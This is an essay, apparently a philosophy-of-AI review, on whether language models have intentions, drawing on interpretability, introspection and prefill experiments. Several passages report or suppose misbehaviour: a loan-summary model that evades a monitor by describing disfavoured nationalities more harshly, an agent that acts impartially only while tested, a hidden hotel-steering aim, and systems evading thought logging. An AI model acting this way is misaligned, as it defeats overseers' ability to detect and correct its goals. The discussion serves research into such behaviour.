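Murray Shanahan and others see a language model as a simulator that can play any character it learned from its training text. Chatbot training makes it play one of them, a helpful Assistant, by default. On this view, that training gives the model no more identity of its own than it had before, and any intentions in a conversation are part of the role. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that this view can seem to leave no individual at all, since the simulator is not an agent and its characters are too numerous and short-lived to count as individuals.

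Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, likewise compares learning from a chatbot to learning from fiction. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, cannot respond to a reader, whereas a chatbot responds to what a user writes. That difference is real, but an actor improvising a villain also responds to the audience without acquiring the villain's intentions.

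Research on the Assistant has made the simplest form of the role-play view harder to hold. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and co-workers had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their average activations in each. A few directions captured most of the differences between roles, and in Gemma 2 27B four of them accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. The most important direction, which Lu and co-workers call the Assistant Axis, was similar in all three models and ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. In one long conversation, a user gradually led Qwen 3 32B to claim that it was conscious, and its activations drifted away from the Assistant's end of the axis. When the researchers prevented the drift, the model no longer made these claims.

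Other findings suggest that some roles change a model more than others. A model playing Charles Darwin largely kept its usual signals for true and false, while models that had become malicious through narrow training showed broader changes. An Assistant playing the villain Voldemort normally still refuses harmful requests. If the Assistant still acts on its own values while it plays someone else, it is more like an actor than like the character it plays.

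Preferences also seem to depend on the character. Gilg and co-workers found a direction that indicated how much a model favoured a task. In the Assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in a malicious persona it was strongly active for phishing. Beckmann and Butlin think this supports locating minds in personas. A defender of the role-play view could reply that the direction represents what the current character would like, just as the encyclopedia network represented its authors' beliefs.

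*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that later training changes the model's relation to the Assistant. Developers train the model only on the Assistant's side of the conversation, and when the model is in use, the words it writes as the Assistant become part of what it reads next. The researchers used entropy to measure how uncertain models were about each next token. Models trained as chatbots were more certain when continuing their own replies than when continuing another model's reply to the same question. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which lacks this training, showed no such difference.

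The chatbot models also settled on a topic early. Asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, Llama-3.1-70B chose from a narrow range, while its base version varied much more. When the researchers started the reply with a different topic, the chatbot version remained less certain for the rest of the reply, in all eight subject areas tested. Asvin G. and Lindsey see this as a shift from simulating a character to being one. However, models also recognised their own text when they were playing a pirate or a scientist. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was lowest for the ordinary Assistant, so the Assistant differs from these other characters in degree.

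### One conversation or many

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the thing a user talks to as a quasi-agent, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as that of an agent with beliefs and desires. The term leaves open whether the beliefs and desires are real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to answer that question.

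Chalmers rejects the network as the quasi-agent because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the hardware because one server can handle many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between servers. He concludes that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a thread. Similarly, an online shopping customer has one basket, even though machines around the world may maintain it.

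A thread can continue even if the company switches models halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch replaces one mind with another. If the switch happened after Haiku had written "His hunger", the new model would receive those words but not the activations for "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit". If the same model continued on another server, it would recompute almost exactly the same activations from the text.

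The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything in a conversation persists in the way a mind does. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also carries activations forward. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 stored signals of 128 numbers each, with 8 signals in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens. This shows that a lot of information can pass between steps, but doesn't establish that any of it amounts to an intention.

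Their own small experiment is more persuasive. Qwen 3 32B was given the transcript of a conversation in which it claimed to be conscious. When asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. The researchers then shifted the stored activations for its earlier replies towards the Assistant, without changing the transcript or the weights, and it called itself a language model every time. The stored activations therefore influence later behaviour, even though the model could have recomputed the originals from the text.

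Experiments could help decide which of the possible owners an intention belongs to. Suppose an AI travel agent keeps steering customers towards one hotel, although neither the customers nor its operator asked it to. It also writes notes that it rereads in each new conversation. The table shows whether the aim should persist after various changes, depending on whose it is.

| Owner of the aim | A new conversation starts | The model takes on another persona | Another model continues the text | Someone deletes the notes |
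|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Assistant, as this network produces it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A character in a story | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| One conversation, as Chalmers understands it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One conversation with one model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent with memory and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Real results would probably be less clear, since training and notes could both support the same aim. Finding the aim in two conversations doesn't show that they share a single intention, just as two clerks with the same training may each have their own intention to clear a cabinet. If the aim disappeared whenever someone slightly reworded the instructions, that would favour the view that it belongs to nobody. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach a similar conclusion about the intentions needed for meaning, for different reasons.

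### Words put into a model's mouth

If the Assistant has intentions, it might be able to tell words it meant to write from words someone else inserted. Some chatbot software lets a user write part of the model's reply, which the model then treats as its own. Lindsey (2025) used this feature, called prefilling, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to test whether models consult their earlier activations when asked what they meant.

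He showed each model a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked which word came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident. In other runs, he added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the inserted word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes said it had meant the word and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

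Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, on 50 random pairs of sentences and words. He compared how often they disowned the inserted word with no added vector, with the vector for that word, and with the vector for an unrelated word. The matching vector reduced disowning most in Opus 4 and 4.1, and to a lesser extent in many of the others. Adding the vector only after the inserted word, while the model was reading the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

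For each model, Lindsey reported the largest reduction across many layers and five strengths of the vector, so a typical setting would show a smaller effect. In a related test, he told Opus 4.1 that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. It detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20 per cent of trials. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

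He describes these abilities as "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He used only a few prompts, the vectors may carry meanings for the model beyond the intended word, and models never encounter such injections in training. Later studies confirm that the wording of the prompt matters. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that an open model detected injected concepts in 39.9 per cent of cases, with 0.8 per cent false alarms, but only when the prompt explained how this might be possible. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found that wording strongly affected results in open models, along with some introspection that its controls could not explain.

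Models also recognise text inserted by other people unevenly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised between 9 and 35 per cent of insertions that went against its preferences, and never labelled its own text as inserted in those tests. In longer tasks, hidden formatting affected the answers, and some models were more likely to identify work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) put Lindsey's question to ten open models, which on average described 25.3 per cent of the inserted replies as intended.

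### A prior intention or a good fit

The model's answers to Lindsey's question changed when the vector was added, even though the text stayed the same. The model could not have produced that change just by rereading the text and working out what it would probably have said. It must have relied on its earlier activations, or on something computed from them. This is good evidence that its answers about what it meant depend partly on its own earlier states.

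It is weaker evidence that those states were intentions. Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism, which he calls a consistency check, in which attention compares the word with the earlier activations and registers how likely the word was. He also calls the Assistant's predictions its "intentions", in quotation marks, because they determine what it writes. But a word can be likely without anyone having decided to write it.

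The vector is ambiguous because Lindsey obtained it from a model that had been asked to talk about bread and was about to answer. It could mean that the model is about to say "bread", that the user has asked about bread, or simply "bread". Any of these would make the word seem to fit. People can make a similar mistake. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the photograph a person has chosen for another one, and many people then explain why they chose the replacement.

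Asvin G. and Lindsey tried to identify the stored intention more directly. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they asked it to think of a food and wrote the start of an answer about haggis, the model usually reported the insertion. They then replaced the stored activations for that request with those for "Describe haggis". In the five subject areas where they tested this replacement, the estimated probability of reporting an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 beforehand. It fell to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement reduced these reports even when they made it after the answer was complete.

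They also made the model disown answers it had written freely, by replacing the stored request with one for a different topic. They conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. However, "Describe haggis" names the topic, so the activations they copied could represent the user's request instead. An answer about pizza would look out of place after a request to describe haggis, whatever the model had meant to write. As in the birdhouse messages, the user's intention is easy to confuse with the model's.

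A better experiment would separate having a word in mind from meaning to say it. Researchers could record activations after telling the model to prepare to answer "bread", and again after telling it to avoid that answer. Both instructions bring bread to mind, but only the first should produce an intention to say it. If adding either set of activations made the model accept the inserted word, the model would be checking whether the word fits. If only the first set did, that would be much better evidence that the model checks the word against a prior intention.

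### What a model is in a position to report

Lindsey's definition of introspection requires that a model not learn about its state by reading its own output, a condition similar to Anscombe's knowledge without observation. But a model can meet this condition only for states it can report.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, set out to identify those states in Anthropic's models. For each layer, they measured how a small change in an activation h at one token affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

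J(layer) = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later token) / ∂h(layer, token).

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's last step gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Because J is averaged over many contexts, the list reflects what the model is generally disposed to write, not just the effects of one context. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. Only a few of these words are strongly active at any time, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that such small sets of words can describe.

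They found that the model also reasons with these representations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading Spanish, they replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then named the language as French and gave the franc as the country's former currency, but it still continued the text in Spanish. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but was worse at more complex reasoning. The researchers compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many specialised processes in the brain can use it.

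After chatbot training, the Assistant's reactions, such as concern for a user, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message. The lens showed "fictional" when the model played another character. It showed "BUT" when researchers wrote the start of a reply that went against the Assistant's preferences. This suggests the Assistant's point of view persists while the model writes other people's words.

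The lens does not show whose thought a word belongs to. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick", which fits the model's own aim. When a model read fabricated search results, it showed "fake" and "fraud", which described what someone else had done. The researchers knew how they had trained the malicious model, but in an unfamiliar model, "trick" could refer to the model's own plan, a user's plan or a plot in a story. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it could easily miss an aim that takes a whole sentence to express.

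Anthropic invited responses from outside researchers, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark. They think a conscious machine would have to make information widely available internally and monitor itself. They see clear evidence of the first ability and early signs of the second, which seems to come from chatbot training.

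They have substantial reservations. They do not think it has been fully shown that information enters Claude's workspace suddenly and completely, as it does in people, although later analyses suggest that it does. The J-space can hold about 25 concepts at once, but these seem to form only around six separate ideas. Claude also lacks a body, a lasting memory of events and most of the self-sustaining activity found in the brain. The lack of lasting memory matters most for intentions about the distant future, unless notes can take its place. The commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes a replication of some of the findings on an open model.

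### Intentions that cannot be reported

The requirement that an agent be able to report its intentions is more plausible if it means that the agent must be in a position to know them, rather than able to say them aloud. As Lindsey points out, people who cannot speak or write can presumably still introspect. Anscombe's account supports requiring this knowledge, since it rules out doing something intentionally without knowing it.

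A strict version of the requirement would exclude too much. An experienced driver changes gear intentionally without being able to describe most of the movements involved. Dehaene and Naccache add that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often invent explanations for the rest. But the driver knows she is changing gear, so Anscombe could reply that people need to know what they are doing but not how they do it.

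The requirement would also mean that, by definition, a hidden aim could not be an intention. Suppose a state in the travel agent leads it to recommend one hotel, find new arguments when customers object and reject any itinerary that would rule the hotel out. Even if the agent could not report this aim, the state would still do most of what Bratman expects of an intention, and it would matter just as much to the customers whatever it was called.

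Bratman's account nevertheless gives a reason to expect that intentions are usually reportable. A state has to be available to many processes to guide the choice of means and filter out conflicting options, and in Claude the representations that are this widely available seem to be largely the ones it can report. Researchers could test how close the connection is by removing everything the lens detects while an agent carries out a plan. If the agent could still adapt its means to new obstacles, some of its planning would depend on states that it apparently couldn't report.

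If that happened and the travel agent sincerely denied favouring the hotel, it might have an intention without knowing it. Alternatively, the Assistant might be telling the truth about itself, and the aim might belong to something else in the same network.

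## Can intentions be settled by looking inside at all?

Suppose a probe indicates that an AI travel agent aims to fill one particular hotel, yet the agent has recommended hotels impartially in every conversation checked. Either the probe is mislabeled or the agent has an aim it has not yet acted on. Philosophers disagree about whether the internal or the behavioral evidence should count for more. Representationalists hold that having an intention means having an internal state with the right content and the right role in the system. Others hold that it means behaving, or being ready to behave, in a certain pattern, regardless of the system's internal states.

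### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers is hopeful about looking inside. He uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, and sets it a long-term challenge called thought logging. A thought logger would take in the facts about a system's computation, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, part of the log might look like this:

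- Goal: win the game.
- Judgement (probability 0.8): moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
- Action: queen to f8.

The idea goes back to a philosophical puzzle from the 1970s. David Lewis imagined someone who knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. In Donald Davidson's version, the interpreter could use only Karl's behaviour. Nobody knows a human brain that completely, but researchers can record every activation in a language model.

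Chalmers reviews four methods that might contribute to a thought log. One of them, causal tracing, locates a stored fact by disrupting a model's processing, then restoring activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. Researchers used it to edit a model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not produced a robust belief.

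Probes can recover whole propositions in small artificial worlds. In one study, researchers trained separate probes to detect names, countries, and which name belonged with which country, so they could read off that Greg lived in Italy. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features much as transcoders do, suit an open-ended log better because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. However, they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a model can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery, let alone the goal of flattering. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and may state goals outright, but it is often incomplete or wrong about what the model is doing.

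None of these methods reliably identifies attitudes other than belief. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs about a board game if they know where the pieces are, but to train one for goals, they would already need to know the system's goals. They could put a goal in the prompt and use that as the label, but the probe might then learn to detect the instruction instead of the goal.

### Intention as a pattern in behaviour

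The American philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasted two views of belief in *True Believers* (1981). On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, which is an objective fact about a person's insides. On the other, it is like having talent, where the answer depends partly on the interests of whoever is asking. Dennett combined elements of both. He thought that people have beliefs and desires if others can reliably predict what they do by treating them as rational agents with those beliefs and desires. He called this method the intentional stance.

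*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. But Dennett thinks the stance reveals a pattern that is really there, as a critic he quotes in *Real Patterns* notes. The critic compares the stance to treating the Earth and the Moon as single points, which is useful but strictly false.

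In one of Dennett's stories, an Earthling overhears a phone call in which a man arranges to bring his boss home for dinner and pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian who knew all of physics but had no concept of intention could make the same prediction by tracking every particle, but would find the Earthling's success miraculous. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett says that such patterns of behavior absorb physical disturbances. For example, the man would probably have arrived with wine even if one road had been closed.

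Dispositional theories are closely related. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which people desire an outcome if they are disposed to act in ways that would help produce it if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they are disposed to act in ways that would help satisfy their desires if that belief and their other beliefs were true. Each definition relies on the other, so behaviour can reveal beliefs and desires only together. A dispositional account of intention could add the patterns Bratman describes, such as looking for another means when the first fails.

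*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that Dennett's approach is the best tool available for explaining what language models do. A commenter objects that someone who says a thermostat "wants" a warm room does not expect it to make long-term plans. People apply one intentional stance to thermostats and another to humans, and the two lead to different predictions. So saying that the travel agent intends to fill the hotel is not very informative until one specifies what else to expect from it.

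### When a probe and behaviour disagree

A representationalist can accept the probe's result for the travel agent even though the agent has behaved impartially so far. The aim might become active only when the hotel has many empty rooms, or another state might be suppressing it. But if the decoded state would not influence the agent's behaviour under any conditions, it would not play the role of an intention. Chalmers himself thinks that wanting something probably means, in part, acting in ways one believes will bring it about.

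A dispositionalist need not dismiss the probe either. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and the agent may likewise be disposed to favour the hotel in situations that have not yet come up. The probe could be evidence of that disposition, as a hairline crack is evidence that a glass will break easily. Both sides have reason to test the agent in new situations.

Dispositionalists and representationalists differ more when behaviour suggests an intention but researchers can't find one with a probe. Suppose the agent fills the hotel despite every obstacle researchers put in its way, but they find no internal state that represents a full hotel. For a dispositionalist, the agent's persistence is enough to show that it intends to fill the hotel. A representationalist would have to keep looking or conclude that the agent does not intend this.

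### A test with two parts

Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for internal representations on several theories of what gives a state its content. Their main example is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules. Probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The researchers also left games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of training, and the model played equally well after that move.

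The evidence for stable dispositions is weaker. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers after playing the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same. Goldstein and Levinstein find such results suggestive but not decisive.

Coding agents provide better evidence, since they divide a task into parts, test their work and revise plans that fail. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these agents' goals and that each session starts without memory of the last. They add that training may have produced a patchwork of habits that depend on the prompt, with no unified set of goals. The first point seems weak, because an employee can intend to finish a task that her manager chose. The second matters less for agents that keep notes between sessions, but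 the third is harder to answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. If a small change to a prompt changes what a model pursues, it is hard to see the model as taking various means to one end. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing users, and the inconsistency is between what it believes and what it says. This second reply could explain away almost any inconsistent behaviour, so it needs independent evidence of what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists have the easier task overall, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals while the behavioural evidence is limited.

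### What isolated probing leaves open

Friedman and Duede doubt that access to a system's internal states is enough to settle what it intends. Researchers typically list the features of a belief or an intention and then look for an internal state that has them. But two hypotheses about a state can predict the same probe results and differ only in what they predict the system will do when its circumstances change. This can happen with belief and acceptance, for example, and a firm plan with a fallback can look like a lack of commitment. The results also depend on the concepts researchers use. Probes of the Othello model gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the game in terms of black and white or of "my turn" and "your turn".

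Friedman and Duede use an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and co-workers to show why behaviour matters. Some fish navigate in the dark by generating a weak electric field and sensing distortions in it. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Researchers had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched fish hunting, they realised that such whole-body signals come mainly from other fish communicating, whereas prey produces a much more local signal. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

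A researcher who tests a truth probe only on encyclopedia-style statements may never see the model in the situations that separate belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede recommend varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and earlier conversation, and observing what it does. They want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. In one study they describe, models gave opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. The researchers could tell, without examining any activations, that both the opinions and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the subject.

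The fish example also supports looking inside, because researchers learned which signals to apply by watching the fish, but the mechanism they found was internal. Researchers can record a model's activations in all the situations that Friedman and Duede recommend. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, though they expect behaviour to matter more.

Behaviour also leaves rival hypotheses open. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues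 think the habit is more likely, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

A system may also behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge. If the travel agent recognises a test, it can recommend hotels impartially until the test is over. The behavioural test is no longer severe, because an agent hiding its aim would pass as easily as one with nothing to hide. Internal evidence could help, although Chalmers warns that a sophisticated system might also find ways to evade thought logging.

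### Whether goals can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more radical objection, which applies to both kinds of evidence. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A common behavioural approach credits a system with a goal to the extent that assuming that goal predicts its behaviour. But if a mouse keeps moving towards cheese in a maze, it might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat it now or later, or to keep it from other mice. However many conditions a researcher uses to describe the goal, adding another gives a slightly different goal that may fit the observations equally well.

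Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because each mouse's best move now depends on what it expects the other to do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations quickly become unmanageable unless researchers make simplifying assumptions about the mice, and those assumptions affect the result.

They do not think looking inside solves the problem, because different systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance.

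This experiment is weak evidence about goals in language models because it compared the weights of separately trained networks, and networks that do the same thing can have very different weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the probes might be at fault. They cite a more relevant study of mice, which found brain activity that tracked how far a mouse had progressed through a task. This suggests that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

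They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model of agents fits a system. But once the model is specified, the fit doesn't depend on the observer. Researchers could replace the cheddar with mozzarella and see whether the mouse goes for it, and either result would rule out some descriptions of its goal. They could also check whether the travel agent still favours the hotel after the hotel stops paying commission. No experiment will identify one exact wording of the goal, but human intentions are often indefinite too. Someone who intends to buy cheese may not have decided which kind.

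Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers make their assumptions clear. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents, which would avoid having to define a goal in advance. But a system that recognised the simulation could fake its behaviour there too.

### Wrong turns on a grid

Arghal and colleagues used both behavioural and internal evidence to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a text grid showing its own position, the walls and a goal square, and had to reach the goal one step at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves lay on a shortest route. This fell to 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids, and to 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like grids.

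A model might make a wrong move because it was not pursuing the goal, could not work out the route, or was mistaken about the layout. Stalnaker's definitions suggest why behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right. If the goal is on the right and the model steps left, it may want to reach the goal but believe the goal is on the left, or it may know where the goal is and want something else.

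The researchers therefore tried to read the model's beliefs about the grid from its activations. They trained a probe to predict what a square contained from the square's coordinates and the activations just before the model began reasoning. A probe that was a small neural network was right for about 70 per cent of squares, much better than a linear probe. The resulting maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. But even on the largest grids, the best guesses for the goal and for the model's own position were on average less than two steps off.

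They then worked out which moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The share was 88.4 per cent on grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent on the most maze-like ones. So if 130 of 1,000 moves looked aimless on the real grid, about 75 of them would make sense for a model that was heading for the goal but had the layout slightly wrong.

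Some of these matches could be luck. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, two of the four moves bring the model closer, so even an inaccurate map will sometimes make a mistake look sensible. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87 per cent against 82.5). The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the goal and the model, but this also made any move more likely to count as right.

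Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from before the reasoning, their best decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent, but it is a weak baseline for five moves because a route often continues in the same direction. After the reasoning, the decoder predicted the first move better, at 66.5 per cent, but did worse on sequences of five or more. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75 to 60 per cent. The model seems to start with a rough idea of the layout and the route, and then to focus on its next step. The decoded plans therefore suggest that the model was sometimes heading for somewhere several moves away, but the decoded maps, rather than the plans, explain its wrong turns.

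The model may not have used the map in the form the probe recovered. When the researchers patched single layers at the kind of position where they had read the map, the model's moves did not change. Patching changed the moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the model gave its move. A difficult grid might therefore cause both a blurred map and a bad move, without the map causing the move.

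Even so, the design offers a way around the gap that Chalmers identified. The researchers knew the layout of each grid, so they could train a probe for the model's beliefs about it. They could then infer the model's goal without a second probe, from how the model moved given what it seemed to believe.

The same approach could explain another odd result. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A probe for doors could test whether the model wrongly believed there was a door. If the decoded map showed one, fetching the key would make sense as a means of reaching the goal. If not, the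 key itself was probably attracting the model.
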